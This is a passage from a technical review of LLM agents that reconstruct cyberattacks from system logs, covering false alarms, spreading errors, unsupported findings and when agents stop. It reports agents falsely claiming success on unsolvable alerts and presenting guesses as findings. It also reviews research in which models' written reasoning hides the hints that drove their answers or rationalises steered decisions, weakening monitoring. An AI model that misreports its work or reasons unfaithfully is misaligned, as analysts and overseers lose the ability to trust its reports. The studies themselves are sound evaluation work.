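Here μ is the average prediction error, σ is its standard deviation, and k is a constant chosen using ordinary data. On CADETS, this method raised no false alarms in the 177 windows without an attack, while a version with one threshold for all event types and a cruder measure of rarity raised 124. The software then links windows that share rare behaviour into a queue and cuts each window into fragments, each containing one process and everything it directly interacted with.

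ANCHOR's store of normal activity includes the usual interactions between processes and with the network, along with the list of high-risk file operations. It also has a card for each known process, file or network object, which records how common the object is, what it usually does and what it usually interacts with. The investigation of a fragment goes as follows:

1. Software retrieves the most similar normal interactions. The model compares the fragment with them, the high-risk list and the case memory, and labels it likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious.
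2. ANCHOR drops a fragment labelled likely benign and adds a highly suspicious one to the case memory.
3. For a suspicious fragment, software looks up the card of every object in it. If all the cards exist, the model judges the fragment again with the cards in view.
4. If any object has no card, software raises the fragment to highly suspicious without asking the model again.

The prompt includes an instruction not to call an action malicious just because a process has a suspicious name, or benign just because the process is common. It also allows the answer "uncertain", but the published procedure doesn't specify what happens to fragments given that answer.

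On CADETS, the model first labelled vmstat suspicious. The card for vmstat showed that it was normal on this server, so the model changed the label to likely benign, and vmstat did not appear in the report. The model also first labelled the address 53.158.101.118 suspicious, but raised the label to highly suspicious. That address was part of the attack.

### The case memory

Zheng and colleagues call the memory the Attack-Tracking Cache. Each queue of windows has its own, so one candidate attack doesn't influence another. If E(t) is the evidence in the memory after window W(t), then

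E(t) = E(t−1) ∪ {f in W(t) : the label of f is highly suspicious}

where f is a fragment and ∪ means that the new fragments join those already there. The memory also contains a running summary of the attack and a list of confirmed stages. Merely suspicious fragments stay out, so a vague doubt in one window can't become accepted background in the next.

The memory helps most when an attack pauses. In the CADETS data from E5, the attacker broke in through the web server nginx on 16 May and returned the next day using a new address. ANCHOR had already recorded nginx as part of the attack, so it added the new address to the existing case as a command-and-control server.

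### Testing ANCHOR against OCR-APT

Zheng and colleagues compared the two systems on CADETS and THEIA from E3, using GPT-4o-mini and a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Model and dataset | Known indicators | Found by OCR-APT | Found by ANCHOR | In the right stage, OCR-APT | In the right stage, ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, CADETS | 16 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, THEIA | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
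| DeepSeek V4 Flash, CADETS | 16 | 7 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, THEIA | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

These results come from Zheng and colleagues, who designed the competing system, but the GPT-4o-mini indicator counts look fair. Zheng and colleagues scored the reports that Aly and colleagues had released, used Aly and colleagues' list of indicators, and got the same totals of 11 and 5. The stage scores need more caution because Zheng and colleagues designed the measure and wrote the stage labels themselves. They also produced the DeepSeek results for OCR-APT by rerunning it with a model for which Aly and colleagues hadn't designed the prompts.

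Even with the same model, the systems also differ in their detectors and in how much the model reads. On CADETS with DeepSeek, ANCHOR processed about 4.5 million tokens for a full investigation, compared with about 42,000 for OCR-APT. Some of ANCHOR's advantage may come from examining more of the log. Its investigation was still cheap at $0.67, compared with less than a cent for OCR-APT.

Adding the two remedies to ANCHOR one at a time tests them better. With only the selected evidence, ANCHOR found 7 of the 16 indicators on CADETS and placed 2 in the right stage. Adding the baseline of normal interactions produced the largest single rise in indicators found, and the object cards added more. With the case memory, ANCHOR found 14 indicators and placed 6 in the right stage. The baseline therefore seems to help more than the memory, at least on this dataset.

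Information about normal activity helped ANCHOR find more of the attack, probably because the model needs a baseline to recognise unusual behaviour as well as to dismiss routine behaviour. But the test measured a different problem from the one in the critique of OCR-APT, because neither score falls when a report accuses a harmless program.

There is little direct evidence on false accusations. Zheng and colleagues traced the five routine activities from their critique through ANCHOR, and it kept all five out of the report. They already knew about these cases, so this is a weak test of how ANCHOR would treat others. They also report that, in the two-day nginx attack, the detector selected 23 windows, 12 of which had attack labels. ANCHOR included evidence from 14 windows in its report and rejected the other nine, so at least two of the windows it included had no labelled attack.

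Across all six DARPA datasets, ANCHOR found 54 of 84 indicators but placed only 31 in the right stage. It did worst on the Android data, where it found 3 of 14 indicators in ClearScope from E3 and 7 of 18 in ClearScope from E5, and placed only 2 correctly in each. Zheng and colleagues explain that the ordinary Android records contain little meaningful information for comparison, and that many of the indicators were short-lived app files.

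An LLM agent can find an indicator of an attack without understanding its role. When Zheng and colleagues gave ANCHOR's investigator evidence from VELOX, a detector that flags only individual nodes, the investigator found 10 of the 16 indicators on CADETS but placed none in the right stage. Another detector, KAIROS, provided more information. With its evidence, the investigator found 14 of 15 indicators on the E5 CADETS data, one more than with ANCHOR's own evidence, but placed only 5 in the right stage, compared with 10 with ANCHOR's evidence.

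### New software and lasting mistakes

ANCHOR's rule for unknown objects is risky because new objects are often harmless. In the example log, a fragment built around backup.exe would include Revit.zip, which arrived only four minutes before the backup and so probably has no card. If the model labelled the fragment suspicious, the missing card would raise it to highly suspicious, even if backup.exe had read archives every night for years. The card for backup.exe could have shown that this was routine, but the model would not receive it. ANCHOR might avoid this if it treated Revit.zip as an ordinary archive when looking for a match, but Zheng and colleagues don't explain how far it generalises file names.

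A software update, a new employee's tools or a one-off repair script could cause the same mistake. Xiao and colleagues found far more unfamiliar records on a real host than in the DARPA data, so the DARPA data are an easy test of this. ANCHOR has no baseline for how processes normally use files, yet a single unfamiliar file can trigger the rule.

The rule does have a purpose. Attackers often bring their own files and addresses, which won't have cards either, and an analyst might rather review some harmless software than miss an intruder. A safer version would show the model the existing cards and list the missing ones, so that it could weigh both. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare the rule with such an alternative.

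A mistake can also spread through the case memory. The published formula adds fragments but never removes them, so a harmless program added by mistake remains as evidence for the rest of the queue. The list of confirmed stages also only grows. Zheng and colleagues note that once the memory contains a break-in and a command-and-control channel, the model can interpret later signs of privilege escalation as a logical continuation. If the earlier finding was wrong, the same reasoning would make the next harmless event look more suspicious.

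The prompt includes an instruction that the memory can't replace current evidence, which partly guards against this. Analysts can also add false alarms to the store of normal activity, which should prevent similar mistakes in later cases. But none of the experiments plants a false finding in the memory, so it's unclear how much these safeguards help. The baseline can also cause ANCHOR to treat an attack as normal activity, if the attacker was already active when ANCHOR learned what was normal. Zheng and colleagues assume that this didn't happen.

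### When the model recognises a name

A model can also misinterpret an event because of what it learned in training. Ghosh and colleagues point out that when a model calls a file suspicious, it's often unclear whether it relied on the file's behaviour or just its name. A model trained on many articles about attackers using PowerShell might wrongly flag an ordinary PowerShell script. It might also misjudge a company's in-house software because the name wasn't in its training data.

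The Auto-Prov system labels each entity with its function, such as "document editor". A language model suggests the label from the entity's name. If it can't, software compares the entity's interactions with those of known entities and copies the label of the closest match. When Auto-Prov summarises a detected attack, it asks the model whether it recognises each entity and supplies labels only for those the model doesn't recognise.

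This is sensible for unfamiliar software, but it leaves the concern about familiar names largely unresolved. When the model classes an entity as familiar, Auto-Prov relies on the model's existing knowledge. A model would almost certainly class vmstat and lsof as familiar, so it would get no extra information about them. Even a correct label wouldn't show whether a particular server runs them every day.

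Llama 3, the model that writes Auto-Prov's summaries, already recognized most of the names in the test data. Ghosh and colleagues therefore replaced some names with random strings, keeping details such as file extensions, and compared the new summaries with the originals. The similarity score stayed above 0.8 out of 1, but the share of the original attack tactics that also appeared in the new summaries sometimes fell to about 0.7, even though the events were the same. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the tactics' definitions. Random variation or the loss of the names could also have contributed, and a repeat run with the original names would have helped to separate these causes.

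The Auto-Prov evaluation also used three other language models to judge whether the system's reasons for choosing a tactic were correct, and at least 80% of the reasons passed in most cases. The judges compared each reason with the tactic's description in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They didn't have the log, so they couldn't check whether the activity was malicious.

In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, the activity flagged as an attack consists of computers looking up addresses for the website Quora. Auto-Prov's summary reasonably describes this as possibly ordinary address lookup or caching, but then classifies it as reconnaissance on the grounds that the lookups suggest an attacker gathering information. Ghosh and colleagues consider the output useful because it offers an innocent explanation and doesn't claim any later attack stages. But an analyst who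 reads only the tactic would conclude that an attacker had been exploring the network, when the records show only lookups for Quora.

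## Faulty reasoning steps and correct answers without support

ANCHOR keeps doubtful fragments out of its case memory, but few agents similarly filter out doubtful conclusions before the next search. A wrong conclusion from one result then determines what the agent looks for next, and the new search can return real records that seem to confirm the mistake.

Suppose an agent starts from e7, in which python.exe connects to 198.51.100.20, and finds no record of what started python.exe. Instead of reading the command line, it guesses that the connection carried stolen data.

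| Query | Result | Agent's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What did any process read in the two minutes before the alert? | e5: backup.exe read Revit.zip | backup.exe collected the archive for python.exe to send |
| What wrote Revit.zip? | e2: aria2c.exe | The archive arrived through a download tool |
| Where had aria2c.exe connected by then? | e1: 203.0.113.7 | The archive came from this address |

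The agent would report that someone downloaded Revit.zip from 203.0.113.7, collected it with backup.exe and sent it out with python.exe. All four events are in the log and in the right order. But the only connection between e5 and e7 is that they happened 101 seconds apart. The agent never searches for domains.py, so it misses the unpacking and the renaming. A response team might then shut down the backup program and leave the attacker's script on the disk.

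A check on individual events would pass this report. A stricter check that required a record for every link would flag the step from backup.exe to python.exe. It would also flag the correct step from domains.py to python.exe, because the log doesn't record that link either. The correct inference is better supported, since it rests on a file name in a command line and not just on timing, but a record check doesn't measure this difference.

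The report also includes 203.0.113.7, probably the source of the attack. A test that covered only the point of entry would therefore score the investigation as a success.

### How an early mistake spreads

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them working on general research questions. The error typically entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The command line in e7 is a similar missed clue.

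Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after restarting.

These percentages are rough, because a language model labelled the transcripts and rated its own confidence as high in only 38 cases. The study also covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents notice an early mistake and recover.

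Tests on security alerts by Tsegai and colleagues provide some more direct evidence. The ReAct agent escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The agent therefore seems more likely to mistake empty searches for a sign of safety as they accumulate. Alerts with fewer related records may also be harder to judge, which could explain some of the difference. One method that had the model review its own reasoning corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

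Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging theoretical result in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They prove that, in their model, distortion grows in proportion to the number of tool calls, T, and that deviations from this trend stay within the order of √T with high probability, which rules out exponential growth. They conclude that returning to the source data about every nine steps is enough to control errors.

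This is less reassuring for attack investigations, because the measure of distortion combines matching facts with similarity of meaning, and the mistaken investigation above copies every fact correctly. Most of the attack chains that SherAgent's designers studied were short, so a check after nine steps could come too late. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) argues for checking an agent's beliefs before it acts on them, because unsupported reasoning can otherwise spread and enter its memory.

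### Three faults and how to test for them

The error at backup.exe is an invalid inference from true records. An agent can also give a reason that had no effect on its answer, or present a correct guess as a finding. Reports with these faults may look alike, but each fault needs a different test.

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference from true records | backup.exe read Revit.zip and python.exe then connected to an outside address, so python.exe sent the archive | Ask whether the same records fit another explanation |
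| Stated reason that did not drive the answer | The agent cites e1 as its reason for naming 203.0.113.7, but would have named it anyway because a threat report lists it | Change the stated reason, rerun the agent and compare the answers |
| Correct guess presented as a finding | The agent has seen only e6 and e7, but reports that 7z.exe unpacked notes.md | Compare the claim with the records the agent had, not the whole log |

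Anand and colleagues checked the models' explanations for 19 false alarms against the logs and found many invalid inferences. At least four of their five models had raised each of these alarms. In 18 cases, the explanations relied heavily on the names of programs, files or tasks, and in 17 they often cited the order of events. For example, GPT-5 flagged a scheduled task called clear_logs, which ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat. It inferred from the file's name that the file deleted security logs, but the attack labels mark the activity as benign. Four of the 19 cases were hard to judge without knowing more about the organisation, so not all of these inferences were unreasonable.

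The analysis assumes that if a model's explanation mentions names, the names influenced its verdict. Research on chain of thought gives some reason to doubt this.

### Whether the written reasons drove the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information flowing from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information can also flow directly from the prompt to the answer.

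On this account, a chain of thought is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. An explanation can appear sufficient without being necessary. For example, "aria2c.exe connected to 203.0.113.7 and then wrote Revit.zip" is a good reason to name that address, but a model could write the same sentence after already choosing the address.

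A common test is to plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues such as an answer from a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

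Young then tested 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed their answer, individual models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user, the average was 53.9%. An analyst who asks "Did python.exe steal the archive?" may be giving such a hint.

Young also found that models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning (about 87.5%) than in their answers (about 28.6%). An explanation in an incident report may therefore leave out an influence that appears in the full reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain because this comparison relied on keywords, and three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

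Agents may also decide on a search before they write down a reason for it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered models' internal activity to push them toward or away from calling a tool. This reversed some of the models' decisions, and in their written reasoning they often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. A model can therefore rationalise a choice it did not reason its way to, although the intervention was artificial and doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

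*Agentic Critical Training* (2026), by contrast, reports a test in which an agent did better when it could write out its reasoning, though it usually chose correctly even when it couldn't. The agent chose between two actions in 400 situations from a simulated household. It was right 86.5% of the time with written reasoning and 80.75% of the time without it.

Some studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggest that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, while others find that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A chain of linked searches probably needs written reasoning more than a multiple-choice question does. However, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects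 chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some changes in model architecture, so the ability will probably keep growing.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) tests a reasoning step by replacing it with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from that point. In the example, an investigator could replace "backup.exe collected the archive for python.exe" with "backup.exe made a routine copy". If the agent still reported a theft, the original sentence probably didn't lead to that conclusion. If the answer changed, the investigator would still need some reruns with the original step, because runs can also differ by chance.

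### Correct answers that the evidence did not support

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* measures how often a model reports something true without having the evidence for it. It uses saved logs of AI agents that handled tasks in a simulated bank. These logs contain tool calls and their results rather than operating-system provenance, but the problem of identifying which record supports a finding is the same.

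Before each tool call, the banking agents were supposed to list the inputs behind the action, using labels such as "in-3". A separate table linked each label to a stored record. The researchers, from Sungkyunkwan University, selected 64 cases in which an agent had used a particular value, such as an account number. They then had two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs and answer three questions:

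- Did the value appear in the user's request?
- Which earlier records contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

The third question depends on the table. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the set of labels the agent cited, and m(b) the record that the table gives for label b. The correct answer is then

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b in B}

where ∩ keeps only the records found in both sets. Without the table, a reader can still answer if H is empty or if the agent left no list of labels. Otherwise it should abstain. The table was needed in 28 of the 64 cases.

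In one of these, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account named in it, citing in-3. Sonnet correctly answered that in-3 meant the bill both with and without the table, but only the table established this. The researchers' scoring distinguishes the two cases.

| Score | Equals 1 if | Sonnet without the table | Sonnet with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The answer matches the full record, including anything withheld from the reader | 1 | 1 |
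| G | The answer is exactly what the visible evidence justifies, which may be an abstention | 0 | 1 |
| D | G is 1 and the answer is definite | 0 | 1 |
| A = G − D | The reader correctly abstains | 0 | 0 |
| U | The reader makes a claim that the visible evidence doesn't support | 1 | 0 |

The next table shows the results for the 28 cases that needed the table of labels.

| Reader | Table of labels | Justified abstentions (A) | Supported findings (D) | Unsupported claims (U) | Unsupported claims that matched the full record |
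|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Restored | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Restored | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Even without the table, Sonnet correctly identified the earlier records containing the value in all 64 cases, so its unsupported claims didn't come from failing to find the records. The wording of the labels didn't explain these claims either. When the researchers replaced the labels with random strings, Sonnet still made 26 unsupported claims, while Luna's fell from 21 to 14.

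Scoring only final answers would have missed most of this. Across all 64 cases, Sonnet matched the full record 46 times without the table and 49 times with it, but 22 of the 46 matches were guesses. With the table, the number of its answers that the visible evidence justified rose from 26 to 49. Luna's matches rose from 43 to 49, and its justified answers from 38 to 49.

Comparing two models wouldn't have exposed the fault either. In 11 cases without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer.

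A fixed program that received the same material as the models answered or abstained correctly in all 64 cases, both with and without the table. Without the table, it abstained in the 28 cases that needed it. With the table, it identified cited records in 24 cases, found that no record qualified in 22, and reported that a list of labels was missing in 18. The perfect score is expected because the program applies the same rules that define the correct answers, but it shows that ordinary software can do this part of the job. Both models still gave 15 unjustified answers with the complete table, so they can misread a link even when they have it.

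Of Sonnet's 26 unsupported claims, 85% matched the full record, compared with only 57% of Luna's. An investigator might well want to see guesses like Sonnet's if they were labelled as inferences. The scoring has no category for labelled inferences, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have labelled their guesses properly if asked.

The researchers removed the table on purpose, so the results don't show how often real logs lack such links. The cases came from only 13 tasks, and each model answered once per condition. With each task weighted equally, restoring the table raised Sonnet's share of justified answers by about 32 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 51). Luna's gain of 14 points is less certain, with an interval from 0.3 to 30.

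### Reviewing the chain of thought

Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu propose that analysts review ProvSEEK's reasoning as well as its evidence. They also argue that tying every claim to the database minimises reasoning errors. Database lookups wouldn't catch the mistake about backup.exe, but an analyst reviewing the reasoning could find it in the sentence "backup.exe collected the archive for python.exe".

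But the chain of thought isn't evidence for what it describes. If an agent wrote that aria2c.exe had created Revit.zip, the support for that claim would come entirely from e2. Even when an explanation contains no visible mistake, the analyst doesn't know whether it describes how the agent reached its conclusion.

An agent's account of its investigation can also encourage unsupported claims. In a separate test in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Luna and Sonnet both correctly abstained on the citation question in all 64 cases when they had only the tool log. After the researchers added the agent's written explanation and its source labels, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet made 28. These additions also made the question answerable in 36 cases, but they didn't help the models find the relevant records. Human analysts might be more or less easily misled than the models.

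Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu acknowledge that language models reason inconsistently, but they didn't test ProvSEEK's reasoning separately. They list "reasoning quality" among the measures for comparing models, yet report only precision, recall, time and token use. Their "faithfulness" scores of 0.88 to 0.94 measure whether answers stay close to the retrieved evidence, not whether the written reasoning produced those answers. The detection scores compare ProvSEEK's summaries with known indicators of compromise, so a correct guess could receive full credit.

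### What to store

To make a finding checkable, an agent system should store the exact queries, the rows they returned with their permanent identifiers, and a link from each claim to the records behind it. The stored links for the correct investigation of the example might look like this:

| Claim | Kind of claim | Records | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe renamed notes.md to domains.py | Recorded event | e6 | File events that name domains.py |
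| python.exe ran the renamed file | Inference from a matching name | e6, e7 | The same query, plus the alert |
| Revit.zip came from 203.0.113.7 | Inference from timing and the type of program | e1, e2 | Events involving Revit.zip, then connections by aria2c.exe |

AIDA, the alert system that Tsegai and colleagues built, already keeps much of this in a ledger, which contains the alert, the retrieved evidence, each proposed verdict with the entries that support it, any challenges, and the final decision. Agents can add entries but can't overwrite them, so a later correction doesn't hide the original mistake. The test software also distinguishes a query that failed with an error from one that ran and found nothing.

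The system should also record which evidence the agent had when it made each claim, since records added later could make an earlier guess look like a finding. It can keep the chain of thought, marked as generated text, to help analysts find bad inferences. In the theft report, the stored queries would show that the agent didn't search for domains.py, a fact that the chain of thought might omit.

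## Missing records and the decision to stop

A stored query can prove that an agent searched for something and found nothing, but not why it found nothing. In the example log, python.exe very probably read domains.py, but a search for that read returns no results, and neither does a search for the invented loader.dll.

### Why a record may be missing

An empty query result looks the same whether the event never happened, the logging software missed it, the record has expired, or the attacker erased it.

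Logging software often misses events when a computer is busy. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) reports tests in which one program flooded the logging system with activity. Linux Audit, a widely used logger, lost nearly all system-call events once the program reached 1% of its top speed. LTTng, a better optimised logger, lost 71.9% of them on a 32-core virtual machine. Ordinary software can cause losses too. *Ellipsis* (2022) reports that Linux Audit's buffer overflowed while recording the flight-control software of a small drone.

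Some storage tools discard records on purpose. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) describes one called LogGC, which deletes events involving temporary or defunct entities because they supposedly don't help to trace causes. Attackers also use short-lived files, so these deletions could remove clues.

At the operations centre that Li and colleagues studied, expired records caused 61.8% of SherAgent's incorrect results. On cloud servers, some attacks had triggered alerts for so long that the earliest related records had already expired.

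To measure the effect of different gaps in the logs, Wang and colleagues hid parts of the logs of ten simulated attacks in their benchmark, APTInvestBench, and counted the attack actions that the remaining records could support.

| Records available | Actions still supportable |
|---|---|
| All | 97.3% |
| All from individual computers, about half of the network event groups | 94.7% |
| Only those from individual computers | 85.3% |
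| All except those needed to prove one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Only the last 4 to 8 hours, depending on the source | 65.3% |
| Only those from the network | 37.3% |

The retention result shows how expiry can hide an attack, but it isn't an estimate for real organisations. They usually keep logs for longer than eight hours, and real intruders can stay much longer than the simulated ones did.

An agent can also mistake a poor search for missing records. In one APTInvestBench run without separate network logs, the agent searched a web-access log that wasn't available, even though it had a list of the available sources. It never found the records showing which program had created a file used in the attack, although those records were intact.

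### How much an absence proves

An empty search is strong evidence that an event did not happen only if the event would probably have left a record. Let d be the probability that the logger records such an event and the record survives until the search. Finding no record then multiplies the odds that the event happened by 1 − d.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that python.exe read the file. If d, the probability that the logger keeps a record of such a read, is 0.99, an empty search lowers that chance to about 1%. If the logger loses 71.9% of events, d is 0.281 and the chance falls only to about 42%. An attacker who erases selected records makes d lower for malicious events than for ordinary ones, so a loss rate measured on ordinary activity would overstate how strongly a missing record suggests that a malicious event didn't happen.

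A strict record check rejects every step that has no record, whether the step happened or was invented. A check that accepts any plausible step could accept both kinds.

### HunterAgent's cost budget

HunterAgent accepts some steps without a record but limits how much guesswork a path can contain. A step that its verifier matches to a surviving record costs nothing. An unverified step v costs

C_dev(v) = α · D(v) + γ · Φ(v)

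D(v) is the distance between the step and the closest known attack pattern. Software turns both into lists of numbers and subtracts their cosine similarity from 1, so a close match has a distance near 0.

Φ(v) measures how unusual the time gap since the previous step is. For a gap Δt of zero or more, Φ(v) = −log(1 − F(Δt)), where F(Δt) is the share of gaps in ordinary activity that are shorter than Δt. Φ(v) is about 0.7 for a gap longer than half of the ordinary ones, and about 4.6 for a gap longer than 99% of them. Zhao and colleagues fitted F to 15 million samples of ordinary activity.

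Software then rescales each measure by subtracting its average for ordinary activity and dividing by the standard deviation. The weights α and γ are 0.6 and 0.8 for DARPA's E3 data.

If C is the total cost of a path and L is its number of unverified steps, HunterAgent admits the path only if

C ≤ B_max · (1 + λL)

When no path can reach the target within this limit, HunterAgent reports insufficient evidence. Zhao and colleagues chose B_max without attack labels. They hid single links in ordinary activity, measured HunterAgent's cost to reconstruct each one, and took the 99th percentile of these costs. For E3, B_max is 4.1. The constant λ is 0.25 and gives longer paths a larger allowance.

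The step costs in this table are invented to show how the rule works with those settings.

| Unverified steps | Cost of each | Total cost (C) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.125 | Admitted |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 6.15 | Refused |
| 8 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 12.3 | Admitted |
| 9 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 13.325 | Refused |
| 100 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 106.6 | Admitted |

The last row shows a weakness. Each unverified step raises the limit by 4.1 × 0.25 = 1.025, so a path whose steps each add less than that to its total can grow forever without reaching the limit. HunterAgent keeps only the six best paths in each round, but that doesn't limit their length.

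Zhao and colleagues give a condition for a finite search. Let c be the cost that 95% of steps in the calibration data exceed. If c is greater than λB_max, the largest number of consecutive unverified steps is

L_max = ⌊B_max / (c − λB_max)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With c = 1.5, this gives the eight steps in the table. Zhao and colleagues report a maximum of six to nine in practice, which at B_max = 4.1 would require c to be roughly 1.4 to 1.7. That is hard to reconcile with the rescaling, which should give ordinary steps an average cost of zero. Even if the condition holds, one step in 20 costs c or less, so the formula doesn't give a strict maximum.

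The time penalty may also be too high for steps taken by slow attackers. The paper doesn't state the unit of its fitted curve, but if it is seconds, 99% of ordinary gaps in E3 are shorter than about 1.8 seconds. A 15-second pause, like the one between the rename in e6 and the connection in e7, would then add about 6.6 to the penalty, which exceeds the limit of 5.125 for a single unverified step. Someone typing commands by hand could easily pause for longer, so HunterAgent might reject a true step because it has no record.

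HunterAgent nevertheless needs the budget to be accurate. On Zhao and colleagues' own dataset, 91.3% of the edges it reported were correct with the budget, compared with 45.8% without it. The tool-using agent without a verifier scored 46.2%, so the verifier did little for accuracy when the search had no limit. With a tighter budget, which only 90% of the ordinary reconstructions would have met, HunterAgent stopped too early and found 51.3% of the attack edges instead of 82.7%.

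### What happens as more records disappear

Zhao and colleagues also removed increasing shares of the records from OpTC, a DARPA dataset of Windows computers for which B_max is 3.9.

| Records removed | Reported edges that were correct | Attack edges found | Paths with an impossible step | Investigations that exhausted the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 88.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
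| 50% | 87.2% | 59.8% | 9.9% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 84.0% | 27.3% | 12.4% | 95.7% |

As evidence disappears, HunterAgent mostly misses more of the attack rather than inventing more of it. As suppression rises from 10% to 70%, the share of attack edges it finds falls by 61 percentage points, while the share of its reported edges that are correct falls by nine.

With 70% of the records removed, only 4.3% of HunterAgent's investigations stayed within the budget. Zhao and colleagues are too generous in describing the other 95.7% as investigations that stop safely "rather than fabricate attack chains". HunterAgent still found 27.3% of the attack edges, many of them probably from partial paths in investigations that had run out of budget, and the share of paths with an impossible step more than doubled. An analyst who receives "insufficient evidence" with a partial path therefore still has to check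 the path.

The test may also be easier than a real cover-up. For two of the four types of tampering, the published procedure deletes a random sample of one type of event, such as process starts or file writes. An attacker could instead delete the few records that link the steps of the attack. Wang and colleagues' targeted test is closer to this because it removes at least one record from every known combination that would prove the chosen action.

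HunterAgent also needs at least one independent log source that the attacker can't alter. If an attacker controls the core of the operating system and erases every source, HunterAgent can't recover the path, so the best it can do is stop.

### SherAgent's unsolvable cases

Li and colleagues tested whether agents stop when they should, using 25 alerts that nobody could trace to their origin from the available logs, so the right response was to report failure. They ran SherAgent and the centre's older agent three times each.

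| System | Unsolvable cases in which it claimed success |
|---|---|
| Older agent | 22, 18 and 17 |
| SherAgent | 3, 2 and 2 |
| DepImpact | 8 |
| ATLAS | 25 |
| OCR-APT | 25 |

The researchers chose these cases because the older agent had falsely claimed success on them. The results therefore exaggerate SherAgent's advantage and can't be used to estimate how often the older agent makes such claims on ordinary alerts. A trial in January 2026 provides better evidence of its overconfidence, because the agent reported a success rate well above the 64.7% that a manual audit confirmed.

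SherAgent's written conditions for success probably explain part of the difference, since the older agent's prompt didn't define when the evidence was good enough. Li and colleagues didn't test the stopping rule separately, so other differences between the agents may also have contributed.

A system that always gave up would score perfectly on these 25 cases, so the results mean little without a test on solvable ones. Across three runs, SherAgent identified the point of entry in 163, 161 and 160 of 175 solvable cases, so it didn't avoid false claims simply by refusing to answer. Li and colleagues count wrong answers and failures to answer together in the remaining 12 to 15 cases per run, so their results don't show how often SherAgent gave up unnecessarily.

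SherAgent also sometimes answers when it should stop. In one case, it picked one Edge browser process by its timing. It could have given an accurate and still useful answer by saying that the process was one of several Edge processes and that the log didn't show which.

### The price of an abstention

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives two measures for any system that may decline to answer.

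A system that can decline to answer can be measured by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* recommends judging the combined output of the system and a person if that person handles the cases the system declines.

With 30% of the records removed, HunterAgent exhausted its budget in 15.3% of investigations. At that rate, an operations centre with 200 alerts a day would have about 31 unfinished investigations for analysts to handle. At 10 to 20 minutes each, they would take an analyst 5 to 10 hours, and some would remain unsolved because the analyst can't recover deleted records either.

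A wrong answer can do more harm than an abstention, because the response team may close the case while the attacker still has access. But an abstention doesn't protect anyone if the case then waits in a queue. Li and colleagues cite the logistics company Toll Group, which failed to find out how attackers first got into its systems in early 2020. In May, attackers stole 200 GB of its data in a second ransomware attack.

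Language models are also unreliable at deciding when to abstain. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites earlier research in which large models tended to answer even when the evidence was insufficient, while small ones abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient. The banking-log test in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* found both problems: the two models rarely abstained when the table of labels was missing, and when they had the complete table, 21 of their 58 wrong answers were unnecessary abstentions. This is a good reason to use software for any decision that a fixed rule can settle.

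### How to read an abstention

An analyst needs to know what kind of empty result led the agent to stop.

| What happened | What it means for the investigation |
|---|---|
| The search found no match in a log that reliably records such events | The event probably didn't happen |
| The log doesn't cover the period or the type of event | The search says almost nothing about the event, so another source may help |
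| The query failed | Someone needs to correct it and run it again |
| The agent reached its budget or step limit | Unexplored leads may remain |

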